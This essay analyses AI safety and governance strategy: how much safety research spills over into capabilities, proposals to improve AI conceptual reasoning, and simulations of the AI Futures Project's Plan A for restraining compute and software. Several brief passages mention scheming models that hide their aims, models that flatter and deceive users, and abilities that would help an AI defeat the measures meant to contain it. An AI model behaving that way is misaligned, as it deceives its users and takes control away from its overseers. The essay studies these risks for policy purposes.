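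*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano, who expects incidental capability progress from safety research to be "a small part of total progress". A more specific estimate from online debates among safety researchers is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The reasoning is that adding 10% more people to capabilities work would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and compute matters so much. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up capabilities, so their effect should be smaller.

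The research equation used in simulations gives a similar answer. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a third of the weight on researchers, 10% more researchers make software progress about 1.9% faster. If the added researchers work on safety and contribute a tenth as much to capabilities as capabilities researchers do, the speed-up is only 0.2%. It reaches 1% if they contribute about half as much.

A small speed-up could still do more harm than the research does good. A related calculation from the same debates compares the two:

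$$\frac{\text{harm from spillover}}{\text{benefit of safety research}} = A \times B \times C$$

- $A$ is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The suggested value is between 1% and 10%, depending on what counts as safety research.
- $B$ is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The suggested value is 10%.
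- $C$ is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The suggested value is 10.

When AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of safety research and also a month of writing laws, improving security and otherwise adapting. $C$ accounts for these other losses. If safety research is about a tenth of all useful preparation, $C$ is about 10.

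With these values, the harm is 1 to 10% of the benefit. Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the result, so the most disputed input, $B$, matters most. Some safety researchers would put $B$ nearer 100% than 10%, and closer to 1,000% for good alignment work, meaning such work would speed up capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capabilities research does. The table keeps $C$ at 10.

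| Effect on capabilities ($B$) | Harm if $A$ is 1% | Harm if $A$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

$C$ is nearly as uncertain. It would be about 3 if only two other kinds of preparation were as important as safety research, and about 100 if a hundred were. It should rise as the rest of society starts to prepare seriously for AI. The suggested value of 10 is a few years old, and governments are doing much more to prepare now.

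Some alignment researchers would raise $C$ for another reason. They think the hardest problems need a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra people can't make up for lost time. A project that produces two units of ordinary alignment work for each unit of capability progress would then do more harm than good, because the capability progress shortens the time available for the slow work. People who accept the estimate above reply that nobody has shown that alignment research is more sequential than capabilities research.

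One correction instead lowers the estimated harm. The calculation counts safety research as only a tenth of useful preparation, but treats capabilities research as the only cause of AI progress. Growth in compute, experience with products and a larger skilled workforce also bring powerful AI closer. If capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of this progress, the estimated harm falls to at most 0.3 to 3% of the benefit.

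These numbers are guesses, and the formula is useful mainly for showing what someone must believe to reach a given conclusion. With the suggested values of $A$ and $C$, anyone who thinks spillover outweighs the benefits of safety research must believe that safety researchers advance capabilities at least as effectively as people who are trying to.

### A few ideas with large effects

That belief is less strange than it sounds if a few ideas account for most of the effect. One reply to the estimate is that counting researchers misses the value of their ideas, since people worried about AI safety have had some of the best in the field, with learning from human feedback as the main example. Another part of the reply is that interpretability will inspire better model designs, with a 2022 architecture as an early sign.

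Averages could mislead here. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 999 of 1,000 safety projects each bring AI forward by a thousandth of a month, and the other brings it forward by six months. Together they bring it forward by about seven months. Someone who multiplied the effect of a typical project by 1,000 would estimate one month. Someone who examined 50 projects at random would have only a 5% chance of including the six-month project.

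An average of $B$ that included the rare project would be the right number for judging the field as a whole, but a poor guide for choosing between projects, since almost all of them would be harmless and one would do most of the damage. To choose between projects, researchers would do better to look for signs that a particular idea could spread, such as a training method working on any task.

The rare cases also matter less if someone else would soon have had the same idea. A method that makes training ten times more efficient has little lasting effect if a competitor would have found it a month later. Christiano makes this argument about human feedback, which he thinks others would have adopted anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls the general form of the argument dangerous, and says that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it appears to.

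The argument is also weaker than it seems, because it applies to the benefits of safety work too. If a company would soon have paid for a method because it improves products, a safety researcher who develops it first adds little spillover but also little safety. By this reasoning, the most valuable safety work is the kind companies wouldn't pay for, which is also likely to have the smallest spillover.

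Apart from human feedback, there is little evidence that safety research has accidentally advanced capabilities by much. In the same debates, a defender of interpretability research could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of it. Another participant argued that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that for years the field underrated the simpler approach of spending more money on larger models. In this participant's view, people concerned about safety sped up AI mostly by helping to correct that mistake, above all with GPT-3. But GPT-3 isn't an example of spillover from safety research, because they scaled it up on purpose, expecting a big advance.

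### Avoiding spillover or accepting it

A strict policy would be to do only safety research that leaves general capabilities unchanged. Whether this makes sense depends on what research it rules out. For example, one project might produce one unit of safety and no capability, while another produces ten units of safety and one of capability, where a unit is the amount of progress that takes a certain amount of work. The policy rules out the second project, which is better as long as a unit of capability does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good.

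The earlier estimates suggest that it does. If the capabilities field is ten times larger than the safety field, work that would move safety forward by a month moves capabilities forward by about three days. At $C = 10$, three days of faster capabilities do as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so a unit of capability does about as much harm as a unit of safety does good. The second project is then worth nine units, compared with one for the first. If $C$ is 100, the second project is worth zero and the cautious project is better.

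Avoiding whole topics also does more harm to safety research than it appears to. If safety researchers gave up 30% of the possible topics, the people who had worked on them would move to the remaining topics and partly duplicate existing work. The estimate's proponents guess that this would be at least two to four times worse than shrinking every topic by 30%. Four times worse is impossible, since it would mean losing 120% of the field's output, but it is plausible that giving up topics does more harm than shrinking them all.

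AI companies have sometimes argued that they need to build more powerful models to study the dangers of those models. This argument is weaker than the case for accepting some spillover from alignment research, because the increase in capability is deliberate and much larger, and the benefit is often small. The easy discoveries about a more powerful model could still be made a year later, and in the meantime researchers can usually work on what today's models allow and prepare for the next ones.

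Research also doesn't require publicity. Anthropic trained a conversational assistant much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out, and used it for research without releasing it. If human feedback affected investment largely through the launch of a free product, a company could have done the safety research without most of that effect.

### Deliberately advancing capabilities that help alignment

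A third position treats some capability gains as the goal. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a future in which AI progress is so fast that people have to hand most safety research and strategy over to AI systems. Those systems would need good judgement on questions whose answers are hard to check, including philosophical ones. The proposal is to make AI capable of automating safety work earlier, relative to when it becomes more dangerous in other ways.

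If a model with modest general ability were unusually good at alignment research, a company could hand that research over to it sooner and avoid training a more powerful model. This could help because weaker AI systems are less likely to be *schemers*, which hide their own aims while appearing cooperative. The company would also have more time left before competitors caught up.

Redwood Research doesn't expect the market to provide these skills soon enough, because companies mostly train what customers can check quickly. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* observes that language models still strongly favour convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflict, which does the most damage where nobody can tell them apart. Forethought has proposed something similar for governments, arguing that an international AI project should selectively speed up helpful capabilities as well as manage dangerous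 ones.

Some of this work is under way. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, a November 2025 announcement, introduced a group including Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper that works on *conceptual reasoning*, roughly, reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can look up or test. The group's benchmarks, which Anthropic has described on its Alignment Science blog, include 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, most of them by Oesterheld. Many concern situations where a model must reason about copies of itself or predictions of its own behaviour. Another benchmark uses 567 constraints to check whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another. The researchers approved these by hand from almost 14,000 generated by models. On its Manifund funding page, the group says that conceptual research helps safety work more than it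 helps capabilities research.

#### How much may carry over

The estimates for ordinary safety research don't apply to this kind of work. Ordinary spillover is limited partly by the small number of safety researchers, which $A$ measures. But if a better model is available to everyone, it helps the whole capabilities field at once, so $A$ drops out of the formula.

Suppose better conceptual reasoning makes safety research 20% faster for a year, which is worth 2.4 months of progress. If a tenth of that benefit carries over, capabilities research becomes 2% faster and gains about a week. At $C = 10$, the harm equals the benefit. If research accounts for only 30% of AI progress, a third of the benefit could carry over before the harm equaled the benefit. That limit is still much stricter than the one for ordinary safety work, where $B$ could be 100% or more.

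Critics think a lot would carry over to capabilities. Current models are unreliable at open-ended research, have poor judgement about uncertain questions and struggle on tasks with no correct answer to check against. These weaknesses hold back AI research in general as well as alignment research. The critics' favourite precedent is the instruction to "think step by step". It began as a simple way to get better answers from existing models, and by their account it helped to inspire the training that produced reasoning models.

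The critics also think the case for going ahead is inconsistent. Its supporters say that conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve, but also that billions of dollars of investment have left no easy capability gains for them to find by accident. The critics argue that these claims can't both be true if the skills overlap with those needed for AI research.

One of the researchers who built the decision-theory questions has answered that the overlap is small. Anyone fluent in Ainu, a nearly extinct language of Japan, could probably make models much better at Ainu without making them reason better in English. Philosophy may be partly like that, at least for questions about values, which don't depend on predicting what will happen in the world. The researcher also reports that capabilities researchers who hear about a new philosophy dataset often say it is too far from what users do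 to help them much.

This reply works better for data than for training methods. A set of philosophical arguments graded by experts teaches a model something about philosophy. But a new way to train models on questions without checkable answers would be useful far beyond philosophy, as scalable oversight would, and companies would copy it quickly. The researcher accepts this distinction and gives it as a reason to work on datasets and adapt existing methods instead of inventing general ones.

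He or she also thinks ordinary AI research skills are the wrong thing to worry about, because companies already train them so intensively that a small outside group can hardly add to them. The greater danger is abilities that nobody is developing commercially but that would help an AI system escape human control, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it. A small group could significantly improve those abilities. For example, a dataset that teaches a model to analyse AI safety plans might also teach it to defeat them.

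#### Whether better reasoning would be used well

The benefit is uncertain too. Critics argue that lack of trust is the main obstacle to handing research over to AI. Current models flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and a model that reasons well about alignment is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is trying to help. Supporters reply that today's models are trustworthy enough for much of the work, and that improvements in ability have already made models more useful. For example, they find Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1.

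Much of the effect also depends on what companies do with the improvement. If a company stops training once its model can do good safety research, better conceptual reasoning lets it stop earlier, with a weaker and safer model. If it keeps training until a fixed date, the model ends up as powerful as it would have been without the improvement but better at strategy, which makes it more dangerous if it is scheming. In its argument, Redwood Research assumes a reasonably careful company with some lead over its competitors.

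Work that depends on calendar time would lose out in any case. Slightly better AI would help AI companies a lot, but it would do little to help people persuade legislators, negotiate treaties or build technology to verify compliance. Redwood Research accepts that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and mostly advises against making AI more useful across the board, since that would clearly speed up AI progress.

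Researchers could test part of this directly by training a model on conceptual reasoning data and measuring how much it improves at alignment research and at AI research in general. If its gains at general AI research were only a few percent of its gains at alignment research, the case for such datasets would be fairly strong at $C = 10$, but at $C = 100$ even a few percent would be too much.

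## Simulating a world that scales compute and restrains software

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation written as a story, in July 2026. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without intervention. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, defined superintelligence in an interview with Lawfare as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. In Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence to 2040. The largest training runs still grow from about $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 to $10^{32}$ in 2035, and the deal steers AI companies towards getting most of their improvement from that growth.

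According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, research on new methods would continue, but companies would have to publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in their frontier training data centres. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. An international body called the Consortium would decide which published methods are too dangerous to use.

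The planners prefer scaling compute to improving software mainly because algorithms spread more easily than chips. A secret effort could quickly copy a published method but would struggle to hide a large data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, one author wrote that the project's model includes some algorithmic progress, and that solving alignment without producing any as a side effect is probably impossible. The authors also expect compulsory publication to discourage research, since companies can't profit from discoveries they have to share. Critics replied that being first is still profitable, and that the freedom to publish attracts researchers. According to one commenter, another author has since agreed that most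 of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

### An illustrative simulation

A simple formula shows how much software progress such a world might see. The input values here are illustrations, not the AI Futures Project's own:

**software gain in OOMs = s × (OOMs of compute added) + e × (years)**

The input $s$ covers the software progress that comes with larger training runs, including the engineering they need and the growing advantage of known methods. The input $e$ covers the software progress that research adds each year despite the restrictions, including spillover from alignment work.

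Plan A adds six OOMs of training compute in nine years. With $s = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$, software efficiency improves by 1.2 OOMs from the larger runs and 0.9 from the passing years, for a total of 2.1 OOMs, or about 130-fold. With $s = 0.5$, the total is 3.9 OOMs, or about 8,000-fold.

| | $e = 0$ | $e = 0.1$ | $e = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stops growing (any $s$) | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Compute grows, $s = 0.2$ | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
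| Compute grows, $s = 0.5$ | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

If compute stopped growing and $e$ stayed at 0.1, software would gain only 0.9 OOMs in nine years, about eightfold. The difference from Plan A is much larger in effective compute than in software, because a halt also removes six OOMs of growth in physical compute. Effective compute would grow by 0.9 OOMs, compared with 8.1 under Plan A with $s = 0.2$.

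Raising $s$ by 0.1 adds 0.6 OOMs to the total, a factor of four, and raising $e$ by 0.1 adds 0.9 OOMs, a factor of eight. The total of 3.9 OOMs appears twice in the table, once because larger runs lead to a lot of software progress and once because the restrictions on research don't work well. A government that saw only the total couldn't tell whether to enforce the rules better or to slow the growth of compute.

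An $e$ of 0.1 requires strict enforcement. Suppose that $s$ is 0.2 and that training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year. If software has been improving threefold a year, $e$ has been about 0.35, so the restrictions must cut it by 71%. If software has been improving tenfold a year, $e$ has been about 0.87, and the restrictions must cut it by almost 90%.

Nobody has measured $s$. The slope for mixture-of-experts models suggests at least 0.1 for a developer whose reference is a dense Transformer. Required software would add something, and reinforcement learning could add a lot if it works much better in larger models. A value of 0.5 is plausible only if one of these two additions is large.

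#### How the model of history changes the forecast

Under this formula, two readings of the same history can lead to very different forecasts. In the main model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, all software progress comes from growth in compute. With the values in its appendix, $s$ is 0.95 and $e$ is zero, so six more OOMs of compute bring 5.7 OOMs of software progress, and if compute stops growing, software progress eventually stops too. But a forecaster could also treat the rates of several-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* as progress that would have happened without compute growth. At tenfold a year, that means nine OOMs of software progress by 2035.

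Both readings fit a period in which compute and software grew steadily together, but neither describes a world that restricts research. The time-horizon model's $s$ of 0.95 mostly reflects software progress that researchers make when they have more experiment compute, and Plan A tries to prevent that progress.

#### Progress before the deal takes effect

The formula applies the restrictions from 2026, but in the story they start in 2030. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they will already have grown by 2.6 OOMs by then, leaving 3.4 OOMs of growth for the five years up to 2035. This roughly matches the plan's schedule, quoted by Forethought, in which the total stock of compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year from 2034 to 2040.

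Software gains 1.9 OOMs in four unrestricted years if it improves threefold a year, and 4 OOMs if it improves tenfold. The five restricted years then add 1.2 OOMs with $s = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$. In this version, software gains 3.1 to 5.2 OOMs by 2035, mostly before the deal. Starting the deal a year earlier would prevent more software progress than a fairly large improvement in enforcement would.

#### Spillover when other research stops

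Spillover from alignment research matters more under a deal like this than it does today. At present, it adds a little to a very large capabilities field. If governments stopped most other research and greatly expanded alignment work, spillover could become the main source of new methods.

Suppose alignment research grew until it contributed a tenth as much to capabilities as the whole capabilities field does now. In the research production equation with $\lambda = 0.6$, a tenth of the input gives a quarter of the speed. If software normally improves threefold a year, spillover alone would make $e$ about 0.12. If it normally improves tenfold a year, $e$ would be 0.25. These rates would fall over time as ideas got harder to find, but they are as large as the whole allowance for research in the main example. The Consortium could reduce $e$ by refusing to approve alignment methods that also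 improve general performance, but this would block some of the research that the deal is meant to allow time for.

### What happens when compute stops growing

The halt in the table also keeps the restrictions on research. A government might instead cap compute and leave research unrestricted. If experiment compute is the only research input and it stops growing, the research equation with the values used earlier ($\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.8$) gives a 16-fold improvement in software over nine years, or 1.2 OOMs. If compute had kept growing, the same equation would give 4.4 OOMs. On these assumptions, a cap on compute slows research almost as much as a strict policy that restricts research directly.

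But these assumptions leave out AI that does research. In an online discussion, a developer of the AI Futures Project's model used it to simulate halting the growth of training and experiment compute. Without a halt, coding was automated in 2030 in the model, and superintelligence followed 1.3 years later. A halt at the start of 2027 delayed automated coding to 2039 and lengthened the gap between automated coding and superintelligence to more than five years. A halt at the start of 2029 delayed automated coding only to March 2031, but the gap still grew to about four years.

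The date of the halt matters so much because a halt stops the growth of compute without taking any chips away. Researchers can run as many experiments as before, so software at first improves at nearly its old rate. The developer estimates that growth in experiment compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort, so without it the rate of progress falls slowly towards 30% of what it would have been. If AI is already close to automating research when the halt begins, the rate has little time to fall before that happens.

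### How scale-dependent algorithms change the policy

In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that these algorithms strengthen the case for capping compute and weaken the case for restraining software while compute grows.

According to Forethought, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP. It would also ban some AI research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in about four years a run at the limit would match a $10^{26}$ FLOP run today. But if much of the measured progress came from making runs larger, developers held to the limit would progress more slowly. Forethought's calculation for $10^{18}$ FLOP and Patel and Han's experiment both found software progress of about 1.9-fold a year at a fixed training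 budget. At 1.9-fold, catching up would take about seven years.

Three extra years are useful, though they don't remove the reason for restricting research. Without another change as large as the switch to Transformers, the cap could last much longer. But developers under a cap could use private data and train on the outputs of larger models that already exist.

Forethought's other argument is that growing compute makes good algorithms easier to find. If nobody had discovered the Transformer and someone built a very bad one in 2026, it might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but nobody could miss an advantage of that size. Larger runs may also benefit from new kinds of algorithm that don't help smaller ones. If so, $s$ includes discoveries as well as the growing advantage of known methods, and regulators would find it hard to keep $s$ low.

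This argument is strongest against policies meant to prevent discovery. Plan A is mostly meant to stop companies from using dangerous methods, while researchers remain free to find and publish new ones. Inspectors might also catch a company using an algorithm with a 100-fold advantage more easily than one using a method worth 20%, because the larger gain would be hard to miss in its training results. Small improvements in data and training would be much harder to police.

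A critic of Plan A described a scenario in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the AI has also become smarter, but standard benchmarks don't show it. By the time the American regulator has discussed this with its Indian counterpart, several other companies have copied the technique. The critic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold in this way. In the formula, halving $e$ from its historical level leaves a total gain of 2.8 OOMs if software had been improving threefold a year, and 5.1 OOMs if it had been improving tenfold.

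The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also leaves open how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress, and accepts that governments may need to limit total compute if that doesn't slow it enough.

#### Which gains reach secret projects

One clear advantage of scale-dependent algorithms for Plan A is that they are of little use to anyone with few chips, so the AI Futures Project wants to encourage them. In the main example, 1.2 of the 2.1 OOMs of software progress depend on very large runs. A secret project could copy only the other 0.9 OOMs, which is about an eightfold gain.

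The two ways of reaching 3.9 OOMs in the table therefore lead to very different gains for a secret project. If most of the gain comes from larger runs ($s = 0.5$, $e = 0.1$), the secret project gets only 0.9 OOMs. If most of it comes from research ($s = 0.2$, $e = 0.3$), the project gets 2.7 OOMs, or 500-fold. One version of the scenario gives such a project the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029. A 500-fold improvement in software after that date would more than make up for this roughly 400-fold difference in chips.

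Some commenters worry most about an algorithm so efficient that a secret project would need hardly any chips. Total transparency would then be a mistake, because researchers might publish the algorithm before anyone recognised what it could do. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like AI. That is fair evidence that such a discovery is unlikely in any single year, but Plan A has to last ten years. The plan would also make much more capable AI research assistants widely available, which could make such a discovery more likely unless the monitoring of their use works well.

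### The danger of stockpiled compute

The deal can fail even if a government gets the software progress it expects. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". They do little harm while the restrictions hold, but if the deal broke down, a company or government could use them all for AI research at once.

His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, so an explosion would be $5^2 = 25$ times faster. By 2040 compute would have grown by another factor of 100, making an explosion $5^4 = 625$ times faster than in 2030, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

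In its suggestions for further work, the AI Futures Project gives a slightly different figure. It estimates that ten times less compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Because the calculation raises this number to the fourth power for 2040, the uncertainty becomes very large:

| Speed-up per tenfold compute | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length in 2040 of an explosion that would have taken a year |
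|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 12× | 150× | 2.4 days |
| 5× | 25× | 625× | 14 hours |
| 6× | 36× | 1,300× | 7 hours |
| 8× | 64× | 4,100× | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to believe. Davidson takes the project's estimate of the effect of removing compute and applies it to adding four OOMs. Experiments and training runs consist of steps that have to happen in order, so extra chips shorten them only up to a point. An intelligence explosion would need a long series of them, and fitting that series into an afternoon would require new methods as well as more chips. But the warning doesn't depend on the extreme figures, because even a two-week process would be too fast for governments to negotiate about.

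Banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips. A government that left the deal could start using every algorithm that companies had published and the Consortium had banned, which would give it a large gain in capability almost immediately. The formula omits this gain because it counts only the software that companies use. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips during the 2030s, more of them could start using the banned algorithms. Davidson worries that each would be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

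#### How much the danger matters

How bad this is depends on what would probably happen without a deal. Davidson argues that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of disaster was only 10%, the stockpile could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

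In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a Plan A co-author estimated a chance of around 50% that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded by 2040. Using that estimate, suppose the risk of disaster is 2% if the deal holds. If the risk without any deal is 10%, Plan A reduces risk only if a failed deal leads to disaster less than 18% of the time. If the risk without any deal is 60%, Plan A reduces risk even if every failed deal ends in disaster, because the overall risk is then 51%. People who disagree about Plan A may therefore agree about everything in the simulation and differ only on how dangerous AI would be without a deal.

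#### The planned deterrent

The AI Futures Project answers the problem with a threat it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from China. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could withhold permission and destroy the violator's data centres.

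Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models elsewhere. The victim might also decide not to act. The prospect of losing its own data centres would discourage China from destroying America's, just as the prospect of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. The project's plan also lets countries keep chips in storage at their pre-deal levels, and China's share of those is much smaller than its share of active compute. By Davidson's figures for 2040, destroying the active data centres would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

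To carry out the threat completely, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would strike automatically. That would make the threat more credible, but an error in the detection system could destroy much of the world economy without any human deciding to strike.

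### Restricting compute instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite policy, which is to stop building data centres and chip factories at first and let capability grow slowly through software. If such a deal failed, there would be no stockpile of chips to speed up the explosion.

Davidson accepts that capping compute has serious drawbacks. With plenty of compute, developers can use very large models that reason in text people can read. With little compute, they would be under pressure to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and under a compute cap all the progress in the formula comes from $e$, the part a secret project can copy. Davidson suggests better information security, a strong preference for scale-dependent algorithms, and software designed to run badly on hardware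 outside the approved projects.

His main argument for starting with software is that it keeps more options open. A government that had capped compute could later build more data centres, but one that had already built them would find it very hard to destroy them because they would be worth so much. This is a good argument about hardware, but software progress is even harder to reverse, because nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked, whereas governments can at least switch chips off. The argument therefore supports restricting both at the start more clearly than it supports starting with software.

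The AI Futures Project suggests, as further work, a version of Plan A that limits capability primarily by limiting compute. It says this version would be easier to enforce. In the comments on the project's scenario, one reader suggested that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. An author replied that this was one of about five plans that could compete with the published version.

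Another reader proposed going further and dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips, including the machines that print their circuits. The reader guessed that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the factories before they could race. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up its data centres than in one full of them. If the project also made one or two OOMs of algorithmic progress while everyone else made none, it might be only a few years from automating AI research.

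Scale-dependence also affects this disagreement. If most important algorithms need large runs, a project with 100,000 chips will struggle to make two OOMs of progress, and a cap on compute looks much safer. If good algorithms are just as easy to find in small experiments, a cap leaves the world exposed to anyone who keeps looking for them, and Plan A's large lead in legal compute becomes more valuable. Better measurements of $s$ and $e$ would therefore help policymakers choose between the policies as well as forecast their results.

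### Limiting capability directly

Instead of choosing between restricting compute and restricting software, a policy could limit what the two produce together. For example, developers could agree not to train a base model whose perplexity falls below a set level. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers, and Larsen and colleagues have analysed limits of this kind as a way to pace AI progress.

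A perplexity limit would apply to gains from compute and software together. Suppose the limit corresponds to three OOMs more effective compute than today. In the main example, with compute growing by two thirds of an OOM a year, a developer would reach it in 3.3 years, or in 2.7 years with $s = 0.5$. The developer would have to stop at the same point in either case, so a regulator would not need to know $s$ or $e$. The limit would also cover spillover from alignment research, if that spillover improved pretraining.

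A limit based on pretraining loss could miss large differences in capability. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. The limit would also give developers a reason to make their base models look worse at predicting the test text, which is easier than making them look better.

Perplexity limits also do not restrict the number of chips. Developers could keep building data centres while their base models stayed just within the limit, and Davidson's warning would apply to those data centres as much as to Plan A's. They could also use the spare chips for more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its base model's loss.
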